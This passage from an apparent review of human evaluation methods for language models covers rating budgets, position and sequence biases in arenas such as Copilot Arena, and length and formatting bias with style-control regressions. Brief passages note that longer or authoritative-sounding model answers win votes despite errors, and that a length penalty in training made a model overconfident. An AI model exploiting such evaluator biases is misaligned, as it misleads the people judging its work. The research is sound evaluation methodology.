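Much of this conflict disappears once we consider what each study held constant. Card and colleagues kept the same 100 items and added raters, so the study with ten ratings per item was more than three times as large. They didn't show that ten ratings on each of 100 items are better than one rating on each of 1,000. They also increased the number of ratings per item and the number of raters together. The table separates these two changes, using the hypothetical variances from the theory section. Every design has 300 ratings per model, and each rater judges both models on every prompt they receive.

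| Raters | Prompts | Ratings per prompt and model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 3 | 0.201 |
| 3 | 300 | 1 | 0.194 |
| 30 | 100 | 3 | 0.102 |
| 30 | 300 | 1 | 0.088 |

Going from three raters to 30 halves the standard error without adding ratings. Going from three ratings per prompt to one reduces it further, but by much less. If ten people all judge the same 100 prompts, giving 1,000 ratings per model, the standard error is 0.122, which is larger than in either study with 30 people and 300 ratings.

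A new prompt is always at least as useful as a second rating of an existing prompt. It is far more useful when the gap between two models varies greatly from prompt to prompt, but only slightly more useful when the gap hardly varies and most of the noise comes from inconsistent raters.

Repeated ratings can still be the better choice if prompts are expensive, for example because a doctor has to write them. Suppose a new prompt costs $c$ times as much as having one more person judge both models' responses to it. With enough raters to make their tastes average out, the best number of ratings per prompt is about

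$$K=\sqrt{c\,\frac{\sigma^2_E}{\sigma^2_{PM}}}$$

where $\sigma^2_E$ is the residual variance and $\sigma^2_{PM}$ is the prompt-by-model variance. With the values from the theory section, 0.45 and 0.20, three ratings are best if a prompt costs four times as much as a judgment. One is best if prompts are free. The true optimum is somewhat lower, because part of the residual comes from randomness in the models' responses, and a second opinion on the same response doesn't reduce that part.

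These results are all about how to rank systems. But an organiser who wants to know whether one answer is dangerous, or how much people disagree about it, needs several opinions on that answer.

### When people supply the standard

Another line of research finds stronger reasons to use many raters per item, but it studies a different use of human judgment. People label items, for example by marking comments as toxic or harmless, and researchers measure how closely each model's labels match theirs instead of asking people to rate the models' output directly.

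Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated significance tests comparing two models. They generated human labels from distributions fitted to real data, then drew model A's labels from the same distributions and model B's from slightly distorted ones. The best way to divide a fixed number of labels among items depended on how they scored the models. When the score was the average distance between a model's mean label and the human mean, collecting as many as 100 labels per item helped. With 1,000 items, the simulations needed at least 25 labels per item.

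When the score was the number of items on which a model came closer to the human mean, more items were better. Homan and colleagues explain that if A's error is 0.10 and B's is 0.12, A wins the item, and it still wins if a repetition gives 0.11 and 0.12. More precise labels would therefore rarely change the count.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended the simulations to categorical labels. For accuracy, which compares the majority label of each model with the human majority, one label per item was usually best, because a majority vote hides small differences. For example, if 70 per cent of people call a conversation safe, and model A does so 70 per cent of the time and model B 60 per cent, the majority of 100 labels from each model will nearly always be "safe", and the models will look equally good. In one set of simulations with 2,500 labels, the better model had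 the higher accuracy 86 per cent of the time with one label per item, and only 41 per cent with 100.

Measures that compare the full spread of answers did best with more labels per item. In a dataset of chatbot conversations with safety labels, Pandita and colleagues found a significant difference with only 500 labels in total if each conversation had 80. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often require more than ten.

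That advice doesn't transfer easily to comparisons of language models. Five hundred labels at 80 per conversation cover only about six conversations. This is enough in the simulation because model B's answers have the same proportion of noise on every item. A real model may be excellent at letters and poor at tax questions, which six conversations can't show. The simulations also increased the number of labels from models and people together, so part of the benefit came from averaging out the models' randomness. Pandita and colleagues had no budget to test their recommendations on newly collected data.

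Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that if the only goal is to pick the more accurate of two binary classifiers, it is best to spend the budget on one label each for as many items as possible, even if the labels contain errors. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that this holds for sufficiently large budgets and under particular assumptions about the comparison. The proof doesn't directly cover votes between two chatbot answers, which are a different kind of data.

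### From translations and summaries to chatbots

In side-by-side votes on chatbots, the same rater already compares responses to the same prompt, so the lesson about pseudo-side-by-side assignment matters mainly for evaluations in which people score responses one at a time.

The size of the gain may differ, however. Riley and colleagues warn that their recommendations may be less applicable to raters without expert training. Judgments of chatbots also leave more room for personal taste than those of translators, who follow detailed guidelines on what counts as an error. This makes having many raters more important and limits what normalisation can achieve. The summary study is closer to chatbot evaluation in this respect because its raters were crowdworkers.

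The translation systems were also easier to tell apart than leading chatbots, which are often almost evenly matched. In the English-German data, average penalties ranged from 0.81 points for the strongest system to 2.96 for the weakest. A study large enough to give a stable ranking of translation systems could therefore still be far too small to rank chatbots.

The closest evidence on chatbots comes from a dataset of 350 conversations in which the same 123 people judged the safety of every conversation. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used it to test how ignoring who gave each label affects a simulation. They compared a version that drew new raters for every conversation with one that used the same group of raters throughout, as a real study would.

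Keeping the same raters made the evidence weaker. With 5,000 labels, the p-value for a difference in accuracy (the probability of so large a difference by chance) rose from 0.019 to 0.045. When the metric was average distance from the human labels, the best number of raters per conversation rose from 40 to 100. The effect was larger in a collection of social media comments, where the same people had labelled all 20 comments in a batch. Accounting for the batches raised the number of labels needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

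Pandita and colleagues recommend more raters per item, but the conversation data can't show whether that is the right remedy, because everyone judged every conversation and adding raters per conversation also added people to the study. In the comment data, where the number of raters per comment can vary separately from the number of people in the study, detecting a difference in accuracy still took the fewest labels with one label per comment. The study also didn't compare actual chatbots. Its simulated models were resampled human labels, with some of model B's replaced at random.

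*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, gives a rough idea of how many raters and sentences a side-by-side comparison needs. It drew smaller groups of raters from a large evaluation and compared their rankings with the full one. The correlation reached 0.95 with about 200 raters for five systems and about 100 for seven. Rankings of five or seven systems needed about 1,000 sentences, and rankings of three needed about 500. These figures are probably optimistic, because the full ranking includes the votes of the smaller groups.

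## How strongly position and sequence sway human judges

The number of votes a comparison needs also depends on what share of them follow a response's position instead of its content. Among human judges, this share has ranged from about 5 per cent to more than 70 per cent, apparently depending on how they view the responses and cast their votes.

### Code completions

The largest effect comes from Copilot Arena, a free extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. When a programmer pauses, it shows two suggested continuations of the code from different models, one above the other. The programmer presses Tab to accept the top one, Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or keeps typing to ignore both. Copilot Arena counts each acceptance as a vote and randomly selects which model's suggestion appears on top.

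*Copilot Arena*, a blog post by Chi, Chen and colleagues on the first 10,000 or so votes from autumn 2024, reports that 82 per cent of accepted completions were the one shown on top. Their later paper (2025), also called *Copilot Arena*, covers 11,604 votes from 1,642 users and puts the share at 86 per cent.

Because the order was random, the better completion was on top about half the time. If some votes always went to the top completion and the rest split evenly between the two positions, a top share of 82 per cent means that position alone decided 64 per cent of votes. By the dilution formula given earlier, a true win rate of 60 per cent would then appear as 53.6 per cent, and detecting the lead would take nearly eight times as many votes. Under the same assumption, the later figure of 86 per cent means that position decided 72 per cent of votes. The same win rate would then appear as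 52.8 per cent, and detecting the lead would take nearly 13 times as many votes.

The two options, however, differed in their keys as well as their positions. Shift+Tab takes more effort than Tab, and programmers are used to pressing Tab to accept the single suggestion that other tools offer. The extension also had no button for a tie, so some programmers probably pressed the easier key when two completions were nearly equal. Assigning the keys at random would separate the effect of the key from that of the position.

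Chi and colleagues checked whether users were pressing Tab by reflex. The median user took 6 seconds to accept the top completion and 9 seconds to accept the bottom one, so they concluded that the choice was not automatic. But 6 seconds may be enough to read one completion and ignore the other. Users who chose the bottom completion took longer when the two were similar, which suggests they were comparing them. Those who chose the top one showed no such pattern, and many of them may have found it good enough and accepted it without reading the other.

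The effect also differed between models, as the blog post shows for two of them.

| Model | Accepted when on top | Accepted when at the bottom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.7% | 23.4% | 55.1% |
| Gemini Flash | 85.0% | 12.8% | 48.9% |

The two models' results are almost equal in the top position, but Claude is about 11 points ahead in the bottom position. Each model had at least 1,000 votes, or about 500 in each position, so the gap in the bottom position is more than four standard errors if we ignore that some users voted many times.

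Moving a completion from the bottom to the top raised the acceptance rate by 63 percentage points for Claude and 72 for Gemini. If these differences are the shares of votes that followed position, Claude received about 64 per cent of the remaining votes and Gemini about 46 per cent. Claude's lead among people who weighed both completions would then be 18 points, three times its lead when both positions are weighted equally.

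A Bradley-Terry model with a single order term doesn't fit these figures well either. If we treat each model's opponents as one average opponent, the top position multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 4.6 for Claude and 6.2 for Gemini. With so few votes, the difference between these multipliers is only a little over two standard errors, and Chi and colleagues had not found a reason for it.

### Conversations with chatbots

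Position matters much less when people have time to read and are paid to do so. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four models at once in side-by-side panels, then rank them after at least two minutes. The researchers randomised which model appeared in which panel, so each panel would have held the top-ranked model in 25 per cent of trials if position had no effect. The actual shares, from left to right, were 24.1, 23.2, 24.1 and 28.6 per cent.

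Only the rightmost panel had a significant advantage. If position did not affect any other rankings, about 5 per cent of first places went to that panel regardless of the conversation. An effect this size shrinks every lead by a twentieth, and a study can compensate with about 10 per cent more participants.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a collection of human judgments on pairs of responses, shows a similar lean of 5.1 percentage points toward the second response. Annotators may have remembered the later response better, but stronger models may also have written more of the second responses. Without random order, the data can't separate the two explanations.

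The table compares these effects with the survey on policy proposals described earlier. The last column assumes that everyone who ignored position split evenly.

| What people judged | Position they favoured | Votes that followed position |
|---|---|---|
| Code completions, first 10,000 votes | Top, 82% | 64% |
| Code completions, 11,604 votes | Top, 86% | 72% |
| Pairs of policy proposals | First, 55.8% | 12% |
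| Pairs of chatbot responses | Second, by 5.1 points | 5% |
| Four chatbot conversations | Rightmost, 28.6% instead of 25% | 5% |

Human judges don't favour the same position in every study, so an organiser can't correct for position bias by assuming that the first response has the advantage.

Some published figures on human votes can be mistaken for measurements of position effects. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, combined 27,734 pairs of responses from three collections of human votes and had three language models judge them again. People had chosen the second response almost exactly half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it 61.2 per cent of the time and the other two models chose it 53.1 and 52.1 per cent of the time. Only the models' figures measure a position effect. After people had voted, Wedgwood and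 colleagues decided at random which response to call the second, so the human figure would be close to half even if every voter had chosen the response on the left.

### Opposite habits

Even a sound measurement of the average can miss a large effect, because raters who always click left may offset others who always click right. Looking at raters individually reveals both groups. If positions are random and a rater ignores them, each vote is as likely to go left as right, whatever the rater's taste. Over $m$ votes, the standard deviation of that rater's left-hand share is

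$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{m}}$$

If responses are placed at random and raters have no side preference, the share of votes each rater gives to the left response varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points at 20 votes per rater. If 10 per cent of raters always choose the left response and another 10 per cent always choose the right one, the standard deviation across all raters rises to about 24 points. An organiser can therefore detect these habits without showing any pair twice. The check works poorly on public websites where most visitors vote only a few times. It also needs a record of who cast each vote and where the responses appeared, which Copilot Arena kept.

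### The same raters, both orders

Showing a rater the same pair of answers in both orders directly tests for position bias. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) did this in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* with 75 crowdworkers in groups of three. Each group received one question and 15 pairs of model-written answers, and each worker judged every pair once in each order.

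When workers judged the same pair twice with the answers in swapped order, they chose the same position both times in 20 per cent of pairs on average, counting only the first or the last position, whichever had the higher rate. Counting both positions, they reversed their verdict on between 20 and 40 per cent of pairs. Random clicking would have produced about 25 per cent for each position.

The experiment can't show how much of this comes from a habit of favouring one position. If the smaller figure was close to zero, about a fifth of votes followed one position. If both figures were about 20 per cent, workers may have had no such habit and instead chosen against their own preference 28 per cent of the time. People are inconsistent even when the responses stay in the same positions. In Kirk and colleagues' study, the model a participant scored highest was also the one they ranked first in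 only 69 per cent of trials.

*PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation, found steadier judgments. It repeated a random 10 per cent of its comparisons with the responses swapped, and the human verdict stayed the same more than 90 per cent of the time on average. Votes that follow position tend to change when the responses are swapped, so at most about one vote in ten can have followed position. This limit holds even if different people judged the two orders, because disagreement between them would only add to the reversals.

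Repeating some pairs without swapping them would be a useful control. If raters change their minds in 15 per cent of those repeats and in 20 per cent of the swapped ones, position accounts for only the extra five percentage points.

### Automated judges

Tests of automated judges already control for chance by repeating comparisons in the same order. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked 15 language models to compare pairs of answers. When GPT-4 judged the same prompt several times in the same order, it gave its most common verdict 97 per cent of the time. When the answers swapped places, it kept its verdict on only 82 per cent of pairs in one of the two benchmarks, so position rather than chance caused most of the reversals. On the same benchmark, the least consistent judge kept its verdict on 57 per cent of pairs. Verdicts reversed most often when the answers were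 close in quality, as the answers of leading models often are.

Newer tests still find position bias. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that twelve automated judges kept their verdicts in an average of 64.8 per cent of comparisons after the two responses switched places, and that they favoured the first response overall.

People are not clearly more consistent than the best automated judges. In Koo and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 chose the same position twice in about 23 per cent of pairs, within the range for the crowdworkers. But a group of people usually favours one position less strongly overall, because their individual biases differ and partly cancel, while a single automated judge brings the same bias to every verdict. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o imitate each participant, the model shown first came top in 44.9 per cent of trials and the one shown last in 7.2 per cent, a far wider gap than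 among the participants themselves.

### Sequence effects in scores

When raters score responses one at a time, earlier responses can change the standard they apply to later ones. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) gives an anecdotal example from an annotator who scored texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). The annotator recalled that, after several subjective texts in a row, they felt inclined to look for signs of objectivity and score the next text as more objective.

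Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, measured the effect with circles, whose true order of size is known. Crowdworkers saw ten circles one at a time, placed each in one of ten size classes relative to the whole set, and could not go back. Two groups of 25 people ended with the same five large circles. These circles received an average score of 8.99 out of 10 from the group that had first seen five small circles, and 6.78 from the group that had first seen the same five large ones.

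In a second experiment, 50 people scored five circles in turn. The smallest came first, then the three largest, then the second smallest. Only ten people gave the last circle a higher score than the first. When Wang and Pananjady asked afterwards which of these two was larger, 25 people answered correctly, but 16 of the 25 had scored the two circles in the wrong order. These 16 people could tell which circle was larger but could not express this through scores given one at a time.

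Wang and Pananjady explain this with a simple model. A rater who knows nothing about the items to come can only rank each one among those seen so far. If item number $t$ ranks $r$-th from the bottom at that point, its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

$$\frac{r}{t+1}$$

The first item always gets 1/2, because there is nothing to compare it with. In the experiment, the last circle ranked second from the bottom among five and got 2/6, or 1/3, so it scored lower than the first circle despite being larger.

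Applying the formula to two models shows what counterbalancing can do about this. Suppose A's response is always better than B's. When A comes first, A scores 1/2 and B scores 1/3. When B comes first, B scores 1/2 and A scores 2/3. With equal numbers of each order, A averages 7/12 and B averages 5/12. A is ahead in both orders and on average, but the average gap is only 1/6, half of what it would be if the rater had known both responses before scoring either.

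The effect is probably smaller for ratings of real text than in the circle experiment. Wang and Pananjady asked raters to score each circle relative to the others, and circles have no inherent standard of quality. A rater who has read many letters already knows roughly what a good one looks like. Zouhar and colleagues found that a stronger translation on the same screen barely lowered the score a professional translator gave to another version, though the translators could see the versions together.

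Experience with the material helps raters keep a consistent scale. Wang and Pananjady cite full-time essay graders, who learn the usual range of quality and can check themselves against occasional calibration essays with known marks. In a small evaluation, organisers can get some of this benefit by showing raters a few practice responses, from poor to excellent, before the scores count.

### Later votes in an Arena session

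On Arena, a vote can also change the input to later models. A redesign in May 2025 let visitors continue a conversation after voting. The site draws a new pair of models and gives both the conversation so far, including the winning response. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* analyses votes cast between 17 April and 25 July 2025. About 70 per cent were the first in their session, and the longest session had 118 votes.

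LMArena calculated each model's score twice, once from first votes only and once from all votes, adjusting for style both times. Including later votes lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and several others, such as o4-mini and GPT-4.1, and raised the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick.

A change in visitors' mood or strictness can't easily explain this pattern, because the same person judges both models in each vote and any general strictness cancels out. Visitors' tastes would have to change during a session, for example if they grew tired of a style that Gemini models share. Visitors who stay for a second vote may also differ from those who leave in their tastes and the questions they ask.

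The text that the models received is a more likely cause, at least for Gemini. LMArena repeated the analysis using only votes where the previous winner was also a Gemini model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's decline between the first and second votes became much smaller, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's became smaller still. These models apparently write better when they continue a conversation in the style of their own family. If so, their lower scores reflect worse responses in conversations that include other families' text, rather than rater bias. The same test on OpenAI's models gave mixed results, so this explanation may not hold for every model.

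The new procedure can also undo same-prompt pairing. After a tie or a vote for "both are bad", there is no winning response to pass on, so each new model receives the previous response from its own side of the screen. The two models answer the same question after different conversations. If the left-hand response had misstated the landlord's deposit as £6,000, only the new model on the left would have that mistake in its conversation history. Random assignment keeps this from favouring any model in the long run, but the different histories add noise that pairing would have removed.

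An organiser could separate the causes by showing new raters pairs of responses from later in a session, along with the conversation that led to them. If the Gemini models still did worse than in first votes, the cause would be the conversations or the responses. If the decline disappeared, the original visitors' earlier votes or particular tastes would be the better explanation.

An analyst who only wants to compare models on fresh prompts can use first votes alone. Discarding 30 per cent of the votes widens the margin of error by about 20 per cent if votes are independent. The real increase is probably smaller, because several votes from one person in one conversation carry less information than the same number from different people.

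## Length and formatting: a bias that pairing leaves in place

Same-prompt pairing, blocking by rater and counterbalancing can't remove a preference for length, or for headings, bullet points and bold type, because a response keeps these features even when its position changes between comparisons. Organisers can adjust the votes afterwards, compare responses of similar length, or change the length on purpose and measure the effect. These remedies are suited to different questions, and people disagree about whether a preference for longer responses is an error.

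### Why length survives the design

Suppose that raters like long responses. In a Bradley-Terry model with an order term, the log-odds that model A beats model B are then

$$\theta_A-\theta_B+\lambda(\ell_A-\ell_B)\pm\delta$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's strength apart from length, $\ell$ is the length of its response, and $\lambda$ is the raters' preference for length. The position effect $\delta$ changes sign when the responses swap positions, but the length term doesn't.

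Pairing and blocking don't remove length bias either. In the earlier formula for a single rating, the model's own advantage, $M_m$, includes the raters' average preference for that model's usual length. Subtracting one rating from the other leaves this preference in place, and adding raters or prompts doesn't change it.

Longer responses tend to win more votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers a chat application in which users sometimes compare the model they are talking to with another. A response won 20 per cent of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) shorter than the other response, and 67 per cent when it was 2,000 tokens longer. These raw figures don't show how much users prefer length itself, because longer responses may also contain more of what the user wanted.

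### Adjusting the votes

In 2024 the team behind Chatbot Arena added length and formatting to its ranking formula, a method it calls style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes the regression, which can be written as

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B+\gamma_1z_1+\gamma_2z_2+\gamma_3z_3+\gamma_4z_4)}}$$

The four $z$ terms compare the responses' lengths in tokens and their numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. The last three come from Markdown, a simple code for formatting text. If $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the two responses' values on one of these features, then

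$$z=\text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_A-f_B}{f_A+f_B}\right)$$

Dividing by the sum expresses the difference relative to the total. Responses of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 before normalisation, while responses of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The strengths $\theta$ and the style coefficients $\gamma$ are estimated together, and the adjusted ranking uses only the strengths.

The coefficient was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Each is the change in the log-odds of winning per unit of the normalised feature. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an extra standard deviation of length multiplies a response's odds of winning by $e^{0.249}$, or 1.28, so it would win 56 per cent of votes against an equally good rival. That is about 43 points on the chess rating scale, more than the 34 points between first and fifteenth place on Arena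 in November 2026. An extra standard deviation of lists adds about 5 points.

Formatting could matter even though its coefficients are small. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long responses tend to contain more lists, which makes it hard to separate the effect of lists from the effect of length.

The adjustment changed some ranks considerably, as these examples from the overall ranking show.

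| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Before the adjustment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini shared sixth place. Afterwards, 14 places separated the first from the last of them.

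LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. Response length was not randomised, so something else may make a response both longer and better. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps adds length and can also improve the answer. The team said it hoped to run randomised trials.

This problem is harder to avoid because of how the regression estimates the length coefficient $\gamma$. Each model has its own strength term, so frequent wins by wordy models provide little information about $\gamma$. The estimate comes mostly from comparing the same two models across prompts, to see whether A does better against B when its lead in length is larger than usual. The regression then applies that estimate to the usual difference in length between the models. But A may write more than usual because a tax question needs a long answer, while B writes long answers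 to everything. An extra hundred words may help in the first case but not in the second. If A's responses were always exactly twice as long as B's, votes between the two would contain no information about $\gamma$.

Regression adjustments for length predate chatbots. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length when analyzing people's preferences between summaries, because their models had learned to write longer ones.

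Arena's *Sentiment Control* later extended the method to the number of emojis and the emotional tone of the response, rated on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. LMArena found the style coefficients fairly stable over time in its data up to July 2025. But according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style had different effects in the ranking of models that search the web, so in August 2025 Arena returned that ranking to the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula by default. Judging by the changelog's wording, style control was already the default for ordinary chat. In May 2026 Arena used the same technique against two other biases, adding one term for the left-hand position and another for models made by the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

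Scale AI adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Adjusting for formatting alone moved OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth. o3 often returned text without Markdown, so its low rank partly reflected how it was connected to the application.

Loading time is harder to interpret. Users preferred responses that took longer to load, and Scale AI suggests that they may have associated the wait with more careful thought. Adjusting for loading time moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before it answers from second place to seventh. If the extra reasoning improves the answers, the adjustment also removes some of the real difference in quality. Scale AI acknowledges that unobserved factors could explain these associations.

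### Comparing responses of similar length

Matching on length avoids estimating a length effect. The simplest version keeps only the comparisons where both responses had about the same length. Suppose that B's response is clearly longer than A's in 800 of 1,000 comparisons, and B wins 60 per cent of these. In the other 200, the lengths are similar and B wins 48 per cent, plus or minus 7 points. B's win rate across all 1,000 comparisons is 57.6 per cent, plus or minus 3 points.

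Matching has more than doubled the margin of error and changed what the study measures. The 200 matched comparisons may come mostly from prompts with a word limit, or from requests for code or translation, where the task fixes the length. A might be better at those tasks and worse at open questions. Stratifying, which means computing the win rate separately for several ranges of length difference and combining the results, keeps more of the data. But if A's response is never the longer one, the study has no votes from which to estimate how A would do when it is.

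In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) generated new responses for comparison instead of selecting pairs. They started from AlpacaEval, a test in which an automated judge compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. They had GPT-4, the reference model, answer every instruction five more times, once in each 200-word range up to 1,000 words. The judge then compared each response from the model under test with the reference response in the same length range.

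GPT-4 was also the judge in most of the study, but 25 people who work with language models judged some of the same comparisons. Five of them judged each comparison, with the two responses in random order. The table shows their verdicts on responses that GPT-4 wrote under three different instructions.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Win rate against ordinary reference | Win rate against length-matched reference |
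|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% |

Matching cut the gap between detailed and concise responses from 51 points to 26. With Llama 3 70B the gap shrank only from 40 points to 35, and with Qwen1.5 72B from 36 to 31. The share of people's preference that matching removes therefore varies a lot between models.

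Concise responses still lost about 70 per cent of comparisons after matching. One reason may be that the ranges are wide. The references in the lowest range averaged 146 words, so a 40-word response could still be paired with a reference more than three times as long.

The references also differ in quality. In Hu and colleagues' tests with the automated judge, responses of 600 to 800 words beat the ordinary reference 71 per cent of the time, but responses of 800 to 1,000 words beat it only 67 per cent of the time. Requesting 900 words on a simple question encourages padding, so a wordy model is compared with a weaker reference. Models that write at different lengths are compared with different references, so their win rates are not strictly comparable.

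### Changing the responses on purpose

Experimenters who set the length of each response know why some responses are longer. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, then checked and edited the results by hand. The answers were correct, contained factual errors of varying number and severity, or contained the spelling or grammar mistakes of a language learner. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and about 50 words.

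Together, the 377 crowdworkers made 5,280 comparisons, covering every pair of versions in both orders. Twenty people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged 200 of these. The table gives chess-style ratings for four of the six kinds of answer.

| Kind of answer | Crowd, 100 words | Crowd, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
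|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Grammatical errors | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

Among crowdworkers, halving an answer's length lowered its rating by 93 points on average over all six kinds, while several major factual errors lowered a full-length answer's rating by only 66. The crowdworkers' ratings imply that a long answer with major errors, such as advice to treat stress with ten cups of coffee a day, would beat a short correct one in 58 per cent of votes. Among experts it would win only 31 per cent. The expert ratings are rough, however, because each combination of kind and length appeared in only about 33 expert comparisons, which gives a standard error of around 60 points.

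Raters in the experiment preferred the longer versions, but they may not have liked length for its own sake. A 100-word answer usually contains more advice than a 50-word one, and Wu and Aji note that the judging criteria included the level of detail. Crowdworkers also gave little weight to errors, which is clearer evidence of a problem. Having them rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately brought no significant improvement.

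Tone can hide errors too. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to sound either unsure or authoritative. One group of crowdworkers scored the responses for quality. Another group marked errors and was told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked 300 responses themselves. The table shows the share of responses with a factual error, excluding refusals.

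| Hidden instruction | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative responses, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked at most about 60 responses of each kind, so the difference between their error rates of 12.5 and 24.6 per cent is only about 1.6 standard errors. They also knew what the study was testing, and they describe their own judgments as not strictly unbiased. Still, the crowdworkers missed too many errors in every condition for small samples to explain.

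The study also shows how hard it is to change one feature at a time. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, which Hosking and colleagues think is why they contained fewer errors. Assertiveness and quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, but this doesn't show whether sounding confident raises a response's score or better responses tend to sound more confident. Judging by the quality scores, people preferred longer responses up to the point where repetition became a problem.

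Asking raters to check for errors may give errors more weight in their overall scores. In Hosking and colleagues' data, overall scores were more closely related to errors when raters had marked those errors first.

A preference for longer responses would matter less if length helped readers notice mistakes. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 24 people judge whether GPT-5's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions were correct. The researchers planted a false conclusion after sound reasoning in seven of the answers. They divided the full set of answers, which ran from 42 to 150 words, into thirds by length.

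| Length of answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | 95% interval for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% | 25% | 13–42% |
| Medium | 81% | 54% | 36–71% |
| Long | 80% | 31% | 17–49% |

Friedman and colleagues see a possible advantage for medium-length answers, but their design supports it only weakly. All 24 people judged all 15 answers, so the study blocks by rater, but it doesn't compare answers of different lengths to the same prompt. Each question had one answer of one length, so the seven wrong answers cover only two or three questions per length on average. The medium group may have contained the easier mistakes. The statistical model also allowed for differences between questions but not between people, so the reported intervals may be too narrow. Even the longest answers were short for a chatbot.

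A better test would use three versions of each response: the original, one with the same facts in twice as many words, and one with twice as many facts in twice as many words. The second version would measure raters' preference for length alone, and the third would show how much stronger that preference is when the extra length adds information. With a Latin square, each rater could see every prompt once and each version equally often.

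### Bias or quality?

One argument for removing the effect of length is that crowdworkers preferred long answers with major errors to short correct ones. Another is that a developer can raise a model's win rate by making it write more, without making it more accurate. When Hu and colleagues told GPT-4 to give detailed, relevant and logical answers, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50 to 70 per cent with an automated judge. With human judges, the win rate was 67 per cent, but only 59 per cent against references of matched length.

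The opposing view is that a longer answer is often more useful. A letter that names the sum, explains the scratch and sets a deadline is longer than one that only asks for the money back. Hu and colleagues found that repeating GPT-4's answer three times lowered its win rate. They conclude that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. The judge in this test was GPT-4, so people might react differently, though few would want to read the same letter three times.

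Both views can be partly right. Suppose each unit of extra length raises the log-odds of winning by $\kappa$ because it brings useful information, and by $\tau$ because long text looks thorough. The regression can estimate only the sum, $\kappa+\tau$, and the adjustment removes all of it. If useful information accounts for half of the estimated 0.249, a model whose responses are one standard deviation longer than its rivals' loses about 43 points, about 22 of which came from useful information.

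If neither $\kappa$ nor $\tau$ is negative, and the regression has estimated their sum correctly, a fair score lies between the unadjusted and adjusted scores, so it is useful to publish both. ChatGPT-4o-latest ranked first on both in 2024, so the choice between them hardly affects its standing. Grok-2-mini ranked sixth before adjustment and eighteenth after, so its standing depends almost entirely on how much value its extra length added.

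Collecting more votes of the same kind cannot resolve this problem, and correcting for length alone can have side effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) examines the training of language models on people's preferences. In one experiment, a penalty on length shortened a small model's responses but also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. An evaluation that adjusts only for length may have a similar weakness, because it still rewards the assertive tone that misled Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers.

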